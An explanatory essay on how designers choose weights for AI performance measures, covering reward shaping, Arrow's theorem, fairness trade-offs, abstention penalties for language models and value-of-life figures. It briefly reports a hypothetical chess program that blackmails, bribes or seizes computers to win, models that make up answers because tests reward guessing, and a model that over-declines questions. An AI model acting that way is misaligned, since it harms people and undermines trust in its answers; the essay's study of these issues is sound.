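*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in tasks that end, every final state must have a potential of zero. Suppose γ is 1 again and the taxi can abandon a trip 3 kilometres short of the destination. If the potential there stays at −3, a taxi that started 5 kilometres away earns 2 extra points for giving up and 5 for arriving, so it has an extra reason to finish trips it ought to abandon. With a potential of zero, it earns 5 extra points either way.

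Ng and colleagues also proved that a shaping reward without this form will, in some environments and with some original rewards, make the agent prefer a worse policy. A designer who knows the environment may be able to use another form safely. The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes many systems that revise their guidance during training. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later work extended the guarantee to potentials that depend on time. The terms still cancel if each potential has the same value when the agent loses it as when the agent gained it.

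Designers should therefore compare measures by how they rank policies or runs, since two very different reward tables can give the same ranking. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences, and proves that neither positive rescaling nor potential-based shaping changes the score.

Two measures can agree on the best policy and still rank the others differently. At $2 million per injury, the taxi fleet's best policy is B and its second best is C. At $5 million, B is still best, but A comes second. The two prices lead to the same choice unless something, such as a road closure, makes B unavailable.

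### When the weights hardly matter

Measures can also rank policies differently in principle and still produce much the same behaviour. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated human arm with 26 muscles to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the right button with penalties for the finger's distance from the button and for muscular effort. They trained more than 500 policies across this and four other tasks, including pointing and typing, and each policy can take 12 to 72 hours to train.

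When Selder and colleagues left out the effort penalty, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100%, though larger weights slowed learning. Varying the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference to success. They conclude that designers can choose from a fairly wide range of weights.

The range has limits. With a bonus weight of 0.25 or less, the arm typically approached the buttons but failed to press them. With three of the four effort calculations tested, an effort weight above 10 left the arm unable to do the task or able to press only the nearest button. Moving towards the button reduces the distance penalty and also leads to the bonus, which probably explains why the balance between those two matters little. Minimizing effort conflicts with both, because the arm uses the least effort when it hangs still.

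How similar the results look also depends on the measure. Some arms tapped the red button with the back of the hand and needed several attempts. This hardly affects a success rate that counts any press within four seconds, but it matters to a designer who wants to know how people would move.

### Arrow's theorem, with criteria as the voters

The taxi's goals conflict more sharply, so the penalty for an injury does change which policy is best. Listing requirements that any reasonable measure should meet may not settle the choice, because requirements that are each reasonable can together rule out every measure.

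The best-known example is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, while studying how a society could combine its members' preferences. Arrow considered rules that take each voter's ranking of some options and produce one overall ranking, possibly with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out four conditions for such a rule:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
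- **Weak Pareto.** If every voter prefers X to Y, then X ranks above Y overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and more than one voter.

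The philosopher Samir Okasha realised that the voters need not be people. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to scientists choosing between theories by criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and scope. Each criterion ranks the theories, just as a voter ranks candidates. The same substitution works for a taxi. Suppose speed, safety and comfort rank three new policies as follows:

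| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | X | Y | Z |
| Safety | Y | Z | X |
| Comfort | Z | X | Y |

A designer might say that one policy is better than another if it wins on more criteria. But if X beats Y on speed and comfort, Y beats Z on speed and safety, and Z beats X on safety and comfort, the policies form a cycle and none is best, even though each criterion gives a consistent ranking. In 1954 Kenneth May suggested that people's preferences sometimes form cycles for this reason.

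Other rules avoid the cycle but violate a different condition, independence. Suppose the designer gives each of four policies 4 points for coming first on a criterion, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last. On speed the order is P, Q, R, S, while on both safety and comfort it is Q, P, R, S. Q wins with 11 points to P's 10. Now suppose engineers speed up R and S so that both overtake Q but not P. Q drops to last on speed and its total falls to 9, so P wins, even though neither P nor Q has changed and each still beats the other on the same criteria as before. The weights based on "twice as important" had a similar flaw, since adding a policy that nobody would choose changed the best policy from B to C.

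Strict priority satisfies the other three conditions, but it makes the top criterion a dictator. Some empiricists might accept this in science, with accuracy as the top criterion and simplicity used only to break ties. Okasha objects that real data contain noise, so a theory that fits them perfectly may be worse than a simpler one that fits slightly less well.

Okasha was responding to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that two scientists can accept the same criteria and weigh them differently without either being irrational, so there is no unique procedure for choosing a theory. Kuhn's claim leaves too many acceptable procedures, but if Arrow's conditions apply, there are none, which would be a much more serious problem.

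### Comparable scores, and the return of the weights

To escape Arrow's impossibility result, Okasha turned to the work of the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's rules use only rankings, which do not show whether X is faster than Y by a second or an hour. Sen showed that measuring how strongly each voter prefers one option to another does not help on its own. The rule also needs a way to compare one voter's gain with another's loss. With fully comparable scores, many rules, including a weighted sum, meet all four of Arrow's conditions, restated for scores instead of rankings.

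Comparing percentages can be enough if each criterion has a natural zero and no negative values. Minutes and injuries both qualify, so the fleet could multiply them and choose the policy with the lowest product. The products are 30 for A, 52 for B and 144 for C, so it would choose A. But the fleet could equally well raise the minutes to the tenth power before multiplying. A given percentage change in time would then count for more, and the fleet would choose B. The exponents act as weights, so someone still has to choose them.

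Okasha accepts that comparable scores avoid Arrow's result but bring back Kuhn's problem of having many acceptable procedures and no obvious way to choose between them.

*Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) shows the same thing happening with ordinary grades. A scientist grades each theory on every criterion, using a single scale with grades such as Good and Fair. Infinitely many rules for ranking the theories then satisfy conditions much like Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem adds a requirement that limits the influence of mistaken grades, which singles out one rule, Majority Judgment. This rule ranks theories by their median grade. If the medians are equal, it compares the grades on either side, and a theory can win the tie by having grades that are closer together.

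Even this rule leaves the weights open. Boyer-Kassem imagines an astronomer around 1600 grading the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus:

| | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency with accepted physics | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

Ptolemy and Copernicus both have a median grade of Good, and Ptolemy wins the tie because his grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. The grades also have to mean the same thing on every criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if voters can have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies again. A designer who grades a taxi's safety strictly and its comfort generously has already favoured one over the other.

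Philosophers still disagree about how far the theorem applies to criteria. *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha, 2015) replies to two critics, one of whom, Michael Morreau, argued that unrestricted domain is inappropriate because a theory's simplicity cannot change, so some of the rankings the rule has to handle could never occur. This argument seems less convincing for performance measures, because a learning agent may discover policies that nobody has listed, and these could rank in almost any order on speed and safety.

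Jacob Stegenga argued that criteria are rarely comparable enough for Sen's escape to work, and Okasha agrees that they are comparable only in some cases. Designers are in a better position than scientists because they can always make two criteria comparable, but to do so they must choose an exchange rate, such as how many hours of passengers' time justify one more injury.

### Error rates that cannot all match

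The second conflict concerns programs that sort people or things into two classes. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examines a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct, and it was hard to have one without the other.

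To see why, suppose a program has the same precision and the same miss rate in two groups. Precision is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, here 0.8. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag, here 0.2. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who reoffend, which is 50% in one and 20% in the other. With 1,000 people in each:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
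|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A precision of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four correct ones, which gives 100 wrong flags in one group and 40 in the other. The false positive rate divides these by the number of people in each group who do not reoffend. Someone who does not reoffend is four times as likely to get a wrong flag in the first group. Nobody can adjust the program to remove this gap while keeping its precision at 0.8 and miss rate at 0.2 in both groups.

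The general formula, in which *p* is the base rate, is

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any classifier. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, only the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal precision and miss rates, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times as high as the rate for white defendants.

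Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for programs that give a numerical score. They considered three demands: that a given score means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, that reoffenders have the same average score in both, and that non-reoffenders do too. A program can meet all three only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or its predictions are perfect.

A designer can usually satisfy one demand by giving up another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. With the same threshold for both, the precisions are fairly close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and makes the miss rates nearly equal too. But by the formula, the second group's precision then falls to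 about 54%, so almost half of the people flagged in that group would not reoffend.

Some of the conflicting demands may matter more than others. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that a group's false positive rate is a poor guide to how well the group fares. If 200 more people who would not reoffend joined the first group in the table above, and the program flagged none of them, the rate would fall from 20% to about 14%, but the same 100 people would still be wrongly flagged. This is a good reason for caution about equalising false positive rates, but a designer who drops that demand still has to justify the remaining ones.

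The designer also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 15 times as bad, a program that minimises expected harm will flag anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1 in 16, or about 6%. If it is 2.6 times as bad, the threshold is about 28%. The program would therefore flag a defendant with a 20% chance of reoffending at a ratio of 15 but not at 2.6.

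### Tasks that come with a measure

Some tasks do fix a single measure. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* says that chess and finding a shortest path come with an objective built in. If the task is to minimise the total length of a route, the shorter of two routes is better. Whoever defined a task like this has already chosen the measure. A driver who asks for the best route home has not defined the task so fully, and may care about tolls and traffic as well as length.

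Even in chess, the rules rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss but do not specify how much better each result is. Suppose one program always draws, while another wins 40% of its games and loses the rest. If a win counts 1 point and a draw half a point, the first program averages 0.5 points per game and the second 0.4, so the first is better. If a win counts 3 points and a draw 1, as in football leagues, they average 1 and 1.2, so the second is better. In a tournament, the scoring system determines which program is better.

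Russell and Norvig worry that a chess program able to act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking, or take over extra computers. These tactics make sense if winning is the only objective, so a designer who objects to them needs a measure that includes more than winning. A single goal doesn't work for a self-driving car either, since a car designed only for safety would stay in the garage.

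### Money as a common unit

Another objection is that a designer could express every criterion in money and choose the policy with the greatest total value. This makes the criteria comparable, so it avoids Arrow's problem. It also settles trade-offs between ordinary costs, such as fuel and repairs.

The fleet's costs were already in dollars, but injuries have no market price. The designer had to choose a dollar value for an injury, and the best policy depended on that value.

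A firm that cared only about profit could avoid the problem by counting an injury as whatever it cost in compensation, insurance and lost business. Once the firm had also decided how to treat risk and delayed profits, it would have a definite measure. But the instruction to take people where they want to go does not make profit the only goal. If compensation were low, such a firm would accept far more injuries for the sake of faster trips than many passengers would think acceptable.

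### A true measure that nobody knows yet

Perhaps a correct measure exists and designers have not found it. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* takes a related view when it recommends machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission and to learn from people's choices. If there is a correct measure to learn, several measures may look acceptable only because the designer lacks information.

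If one person's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, they determine a utility function except for its scale and zero point, which don't affect how it ranks options. A designer working for that person can be wrong about the measure and can correct the mistake by asking better questions. But the measure then depends on the person as well as the task. Two fleet owners could give the same designer the same instruction, and one might value preventing an injury at $5 million and the other at $20 million.

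Only one of these trade-offs may be morally correct, in which case at least one of the owners is mistaken. But neither owner could discover the mistake by studying the instruction more closely, and the fleet needs a measure before moral philosophers agree on which trade-off is correct.

The designer may also have less to discover than the objection assumes. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that people may not have consistent preferences, either individually or as a group. An owner who has never weighed injuries against hours of passengers' time may have no exact trade-off in mind, and might answer differently depending on which comparison the designer asked about first. Further questions could then help the owner settle on a trade-off, but they would not reveal one the owner already had.

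## When designers disagree about the weights

If a task leaves the weights open, two well-informed designers can choose different ones. Designers can also disagree because one has the facts wrong or because they have different users in mind. They should check for both causes before treating the dispute as one about values.

Suppose a health service is building an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines. It uses a language model, which can also reply "I don't know". Two designers agree that a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns nothing. One wants to deduct 1 point for a wrong answer, and the other wants to deduct 9. They could be disagreeing about any of four things:

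| Subject | What the designers might think | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One expects 2 in every 1,000 wrong answers to injure someone, the other 20 | Records of what happened to patients |
| Measurement | One trusts the marking scheme, while the other thinks it marks many harmless answers wrong | Asking pharmacists to re-mark a sample |
| Circumstances | One pictures a patient at a pharmacy counter, the other a patient alone at night | Finding out who will use the assistant, or using two measures |
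| Value | They agree on all of this but not on how many useful answers would make up for one injury | No further information about the assistant |

If both designers knew everything relevant about the assistant and its users, any remaining disagreement would be about value. To check whether they disagree about value, they can ignore the points and compare complete descriptions of what happens. For example, they could decide whether one version of the assistant is better than another if each year it gives 5,000 more patients a useful answer but injures one more. If the designers agree about every such comparison, they have the same values, and their different penalties must have another cause. Taxi designers who disagree about how heavily to penalize an injury could use the same test.

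The categories overlap a little. A designer who reads the records of injured patients may learn that injuries are more common than she thought, and may also come to think that each one is worse. Attitudes to risk belong with values, because two people who agree on every probability can still differ about how cautious to be.

### Answer or abstain

The two penalties imply different rules for how sure the assistant should be before it answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make up facts partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A wrong guess then loses no points, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. The paper proposes that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer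 should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

To see why the penalty has this form, suppose the model has a probability *p* of being right. Answering earns 1 point with probability *p* and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = [*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*]/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Abstaining scores 0. Since 1 − *t* is positive, answering has the higher expected score exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 to a threshold of 0.9. The expected score for answering is then:

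| Chance of being right | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | −6 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −2 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The two designers therefore disagree only about how the assistant should handle questions when it is between 50% and 90% sure of the answer.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If a right answer is better than "I don't know" by *G* and a wrong answer is worse by *H*, answering is the better choice when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H*/(*G* + *H*), where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. In a trivia game where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the threshold is 0.5. If the game has no penalty, a player should always guess. In a clinic, compared with sending the patient to a pharmacist, a wrong dose might be nine times as bad as a right one is good, which gives a threshold of 0.9. One person could consistently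 accept both thresholds, because the circumstances differ.

The harm from abstaining also depends on circumstances. If the nearest pharmacist is a day's journey away, a patient who hears "I don't know" may have to guess. Compared with abstaining, a right answer then helps more and a wrong one does less additional harm, so the threshold for answering should be lower than in a city hospital.

Two scores can look different and still have the same threshold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, so at a threshold of 0.85 they are worth 0.15 and −0.85. This is the earlier score multiplied by 1 − *t*, so the best decision on any one question is the same. But the form matters when a tester averages over several thresholds to avoid choosing one. If a model behaves the same way at every threshold, the average is still equivalent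 to a single threshold, and the form determines which one. Suppose half the questions have a threshold of 0.5 and half 0.9. In the earlier form, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 or 9, which averages to 5 and is equivalent to a threshold of 0.83. In the rescaled form, a right answer earns 0.3 on average and a wrong one loses 0.7, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.7.

### When a disagreement about value is legitimate

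Suppose the health service has three versions of the assistant, which give these results on 100 questions:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | −300 |
| Moderate | 50 | 15 | 35 | 35 | −85 |
| Cautious | 35 | 2 | 63 | 33 | 17 |

One designer chooses the moderate version and the other the cautious one. If they agree about the facts, the marking and the users, it seems fair to call their disagreement legitimate when it meets three conditions:

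- Neither measure prefers a dominated option.
- Both measures pass the checks that the designers share.
- No argument compels either designer to change sides.

If right and wrong answers are the only attributes, any positive penalty meets the first condition, because more right answers always raise the score and more wrong ones always lower it. A measure that counted the questions answered would fail, because it would rank the bold version above one that got the same 60 questions right and declined the other 40. Plain accuracy, which has a penalty of zero, would rank those two equally, so it would give the health service no reason to avoid the 40 wrong answers.

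The designers might take a shared check from a published policy. OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls this ranking vague. Penalties of 1 and 9 for a wrong answer both fit it, but so would penalties of 0.01 and 1,000. A stricter check could show that both designers are wrong. Suppose they agree that a version that invents one fatal dose should score below a version that declines every question, which scores 0. If the first version gets 60 other questions right, it scores 59 with a penalty of 1 and 51 with a penalty of 9, so both measures fail. The designers would have to separate fatal mistakes from minor ones before they could return to their disagreement about the penalty.

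The third condition is the hardest to apply. A designer who wants a penalty of 9 for questions about one heart drug and 1 for questions about another that is equally dangerous has to find a relevant difference or change one of the penalties. But if neither designer is inconsistent and each has heard the other's reasons, they can say only that nobody has yet found a decisive argument. If somebody finds one, their disagreement could stop being legitimate.

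### How current tests score a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten widely used tests of language models. Nine graded each answer or requirement as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four common tests still give no credit for abstaining. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

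Tests that do penalise mistakes use different thresholds. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, publishes a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. On the test's results page, a net score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests assistants that look up answers in a company's documents, uses a penalty of 4 and therefore a threshold of 0.8. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which evaluates models on mechanical engineering problems, uses a threshold of 0.9. These choices may reflect different circumstances more than different values, since a mistake in a machine part can be more dangerous than a mistake about history.

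*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., *Nature*, 2026) tests a simple filter on four models. Each model answered every factual question twice, and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Without the filter, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong. With it, the figures were 61% and 9%. The filter therefore lost 10 right answers in every 100 questions and prevented 19 wrong ones, so it raises the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 10/19, or about 0.53, relative to one point for a right answer. The same calculation gives break-even penalties of between roughly 0.2 and 0.4 for the other three models. A designer who cares only about accuracy should reject the filter, but two designers who disagree about whether the penalty should be 1 or 9 should both use it.

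Combining scores can set a confidence threshold for answering that nobody chose. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a main index that gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate 5%. The original version of the test defined the hallucination rate as the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers instead of refusals. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%, so it earns 5 index points for accuracy and 3 for not hallucinating. If it answers ten of the questions it had declined, its total rises from 8 to 8.03 if seven are right, but falls to 7.87 if only six are. A weaker model, with 30 right, 20 wrong and 50 declined, gains slightly from ten more answers even if only five are right. The better-informed model therefore has to be more confident before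 answering raises its score, which probably wasn't anyone's aim.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions. Avoiding hallucinations has a weight of 10% in the healthcare and legal indexes and 5% in finance, but no separate weight in engineering, economics, or strategy and operations. According to its *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, the weights reflect how often each ability comes up in the profession's real tasks. But frequency doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does. Kalai and colleagues' example of a harmful error, a wrong capacity limit for a lift, comes from engineering, where avoiding hallucinations has no separate weight.

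Some tests go further than any fixed penalty. Artificial Analysis gives zero for a whole legal task if the model makes a material false statement, however good the rest is. But when it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that although models should never make up facts, in coding it can be useful to try something that might not work. A programmer can often run the code to see whether it works, but it isn't safe for a patient to test a dose by taking it.

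Stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question would let people with different values use the same model. Kalai and colleagues suggest that one model could then be best at every threshold, because it would answer more often at 0.5 than at 0.9. If the threshold is hidden, the model can't reliably adjust to the tester's preference, and no imperfect model will generally be best for everyone.

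Models don't yet follow stated thresholds reliably. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty made it better to decline most of them. Models can also be too cautious. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions in one study when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. In other studies, the wording of the option to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. In the *Nature* experiment, the four models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero without the filter, so they would have done better to decline everything. Two designers who see a model do badly at a threshold of 0.9 may therefore agree about the threshold but disagree about whether the model can follow it,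 which is a question of fact.

### The price of a statistical life

Governments face the same problem when they decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Many use a value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk and is not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $120 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death.

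The US Department of Transportation's guidance values preventing one death at $13.7 million for analyses with a base year of 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is about $11.5 million in 2024 prices after adjusting for inflation alone. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1.25 billion and prevent 100 deaths, or $12.5 million per death. The rule would pass under the Department of Transportation's figure but fail under the EPA's. It would also fail, by a wide margin, under the values of a little over £2 million that Britain's transport department has used in recent years.

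Most of the gap between the EPA's figure and the Department of Transportation's seems to come from measurement, so it doesn't show that the Department of Transportation cares more about human life. The EPA's figure comes from 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991, while the Department of Transportation's comes from later studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous work. The two agencies also adjust differently for rising incomes. The gap between Britain and the United States is partly due to income, since Americans have higher incomes on average and can pay more for safety. Britain's estimates have also relied on surveys more than on wages.

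Some disagreements about weights would remain even with better studies. US agencies generally use the same value for rich and poor people, even though rich people will pay more to reduce a risk. Age has been more controversial. In 2003, after protests, the EPA abandoned an alternative calculation that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less. Suppose one programme would save ten people who each have 5 years left to live, and another would save four people who each have 40. The first saves more lives, but the second saves 160 years of life compared with 50. Neither programme dominates the other on these two attributes, so officials who agreed on every number could still disagree about which to fund.

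### Different weights from the same preferences

An experiment with reward functions shows how easily people can mistake a difference in weights for a difference in values. It relies on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the score for agreement with a person's preferences that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced. The person compares pairs of runs, or of policies whose results depend on chance, and says which is better. The reward function ranks the same pairs by their expected total reward. If *P* is the number of pairs on which they agree and *Q* the number on which they disagree, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

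(*P* − *Q*)/(*P* + *Q*).

The coefficient is 1 when the reward function and the person agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. With ties, the denominator becomes the square root of (*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*), where *X* is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function and *Y* is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car. A safe trip is worth 10 points, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A policy with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected score of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather leave the car parked but agrees with the rest of the ranking. The four options make six pairs, and the reward function orders five of them as the person does, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Lowering the value of a crash to −100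 gives the risky policy an expected score of −1 and raises the coefficient to 1. Any value below −90 would also raise it to 1, so two designers who chose −100 and −10,000 would rank these four options the same way.

In that paper's study, 11 people who work with reinforcement learning chose between reward functions that someone else had written. Seeing the coefficient made them 41% more successful at picking one that produced good behaviour, and 82% preferred having it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing the weights themselves. There were eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. All the participants tried to match the preferences of the same expert, one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. They watched 15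 of these pairs and could change their weights as often as they liked.

After each change, all eleven participants saw the total reward that their weights gave to each clip, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each person's final weights and measured how often the agents landed on the pad. The average success rate was 0.63 for people who had seen the coefficient and 0.20 for those who had not. The first group also reported a workload about 30% lower, though they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

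The difference in success was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but it depends on very few people. The average success rate of 0.20 comes from one person whose agents succeeded 99.2% of the time and four whose agents never did. In the group with the coefficient, three people's weights produced near-perfect results, while the other three had success rates of 0%, 17% and 60%.

The weights themselves varied enormously. The reward for a safe landing ranged from 5 to 10,000. The weight on distance, where a negative number rewards the lander for approaching the pad, ranged from −2,000 to 3. Here are some of the weights that four participants chose:

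| Saw the coefficient? | Distance | Tilt | Each engine | Crash | Safe landing | Coefficient | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0.68 | 0% |
| No | −2,000 | −10 | −1 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0.64 | 99.2% |
| Yes | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0.62 | 100% |
| Yes | −100 | −100 | 0 | −50 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 99.2% |

Some of the variation is only scale, since multiplying every weight by 100 doesn't change which behavior scores best. But the ratio of the safe-landing weight to the distance weight was also 200 times higher for the last participant than for the second, and both did well. This may be partly because the distance reward depends on the change in distance at each step. As with potential-based shaping, these changes nearly cancel out over a run, so a large distance weight mainly rewards ending near the pad, which the expert wanted anyway.

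Small differences in weights could matter much more. The first and third participants gave the same weights to distance, crashes and safe landings, yet the first participant's agents never succeeded and the third's always did. The first participant also deducted 0.1 points for each running engine at every step, so running both engines for 50 steps would cancel the whole reward for landing safely. That deduction may be why those agents failed, though the two participants also chose different weights for tilt and speed. The first participant could not have seen the problem from the coefficient, which was slightly higher for the weights that failed.

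Some participants made mistakes. Two gave distance a positive weight, which rewards the lander for moving away from the pad, and one rewarded crashing. None of their agents landed on the pad. The participants were all trying to express one person's preferences, but someone who saw only their 11 sets of weights might think they had wildly different views about safety, fuel and speed. Designers who choose different weights therefore don't necessarily have different values.

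Two designers can use the same coefficient to check for this by comparing how their reward functions rank the same set of runs, instead of comparing one reward function with a person's preferences. A result of 1 means that their weights agree on every pair in the set, however different the numbers look. If the result is lower, they can watch the runs that their measures rank differently and say which they prefer. If they both prefer the same one, at least one of them has chosen weights that don't express what that designer wants.

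### What philosophers say about the disagreements that remain

People with the same aims may still disagree about the weights. Thomas Kuhn described scientists who share criteria for choosing theories but weigh them differently, and in a 1973 lecture, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, he argued that this variety has an advantage. If all scientists followed one procedure, they would adopt or reject a new theory at the same moment, perhaps before anyone had developed it enough to test it properly.

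Designers get only part of this advantage. Several health services could try different penalties and learn from one another's results. But a patient who asks a question gets an answer from one assistant, whose designers had to choose a penalty.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls parity. Suppose a designer has studied the moderate and cautious assistants and judges neither to be better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. So if the moderate assistant improves by one right answer in every 100 questions and the designer still doesn't think it better, the two were not equal to begin with. A penalty can't represent this judgement, because any single penalty makes one assistant better or the two equal. At a penalty of 15/13,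 or about 1.15, they tie, and the extra right answer would make the moderate assistant better.

The two versions might instead be incomparable, but Chang argues against this. Everyone would agree that the moderate version is better than a terrible one that gets almost everything wrong. Designers could improve the terrible version in small steps until it became the cautious one, and it would be strange if one small step made two comparable options impossible to compare. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can rationally commit to one, and the commitment itself can give them a reason to prefer it.

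Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), was more concerned with how to act before a conflict is resolved. He thought that someone torn between two ways of valuing the options should consider every way they have not ruled out, rather than pretend to have settled on one. They should then reject any option that none of these ways ranks best. For a health service that can't decide between penalties of 1 and 9, this rules out the bold version and leaves the moderate one, which is best at penalties below 1.15, and the cautious one, which is best above that.

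Levi's rule also excludes some options that no other option dominates. A fourth version with 40 right answers and 8 wrong ones makes fewer mistakes than the moderate version and gives more right answers than the cautious one, but it does not score highest under any penalty for wrong answers. The health service could use a secondary standard, such as avoiding the worst result, to choose between the two versions that remain. That would favour the cautious version, but Levi would not say that this choice settled how bad a wrong answer is.

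Chang and Levi were mainly concerned with what one person should choose. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked why reasonable people go on disagreeing, and he answered with a list of difficulties he called the burdens of judgement. Evidence can be complex and conflicting, people who agree about which considerations matter can weight them differently, and people's experience of life affects how they weigh them. A nurse who has treated poisoned patients and a doctor who has seen patients go without treatment might choose different penalties without either being careless or selfish. Rawls's list includes disagreements about facts as well as values, so he would count some disputes as reasonable even though full information would end them. That seems right in practice, since designers never have full information.

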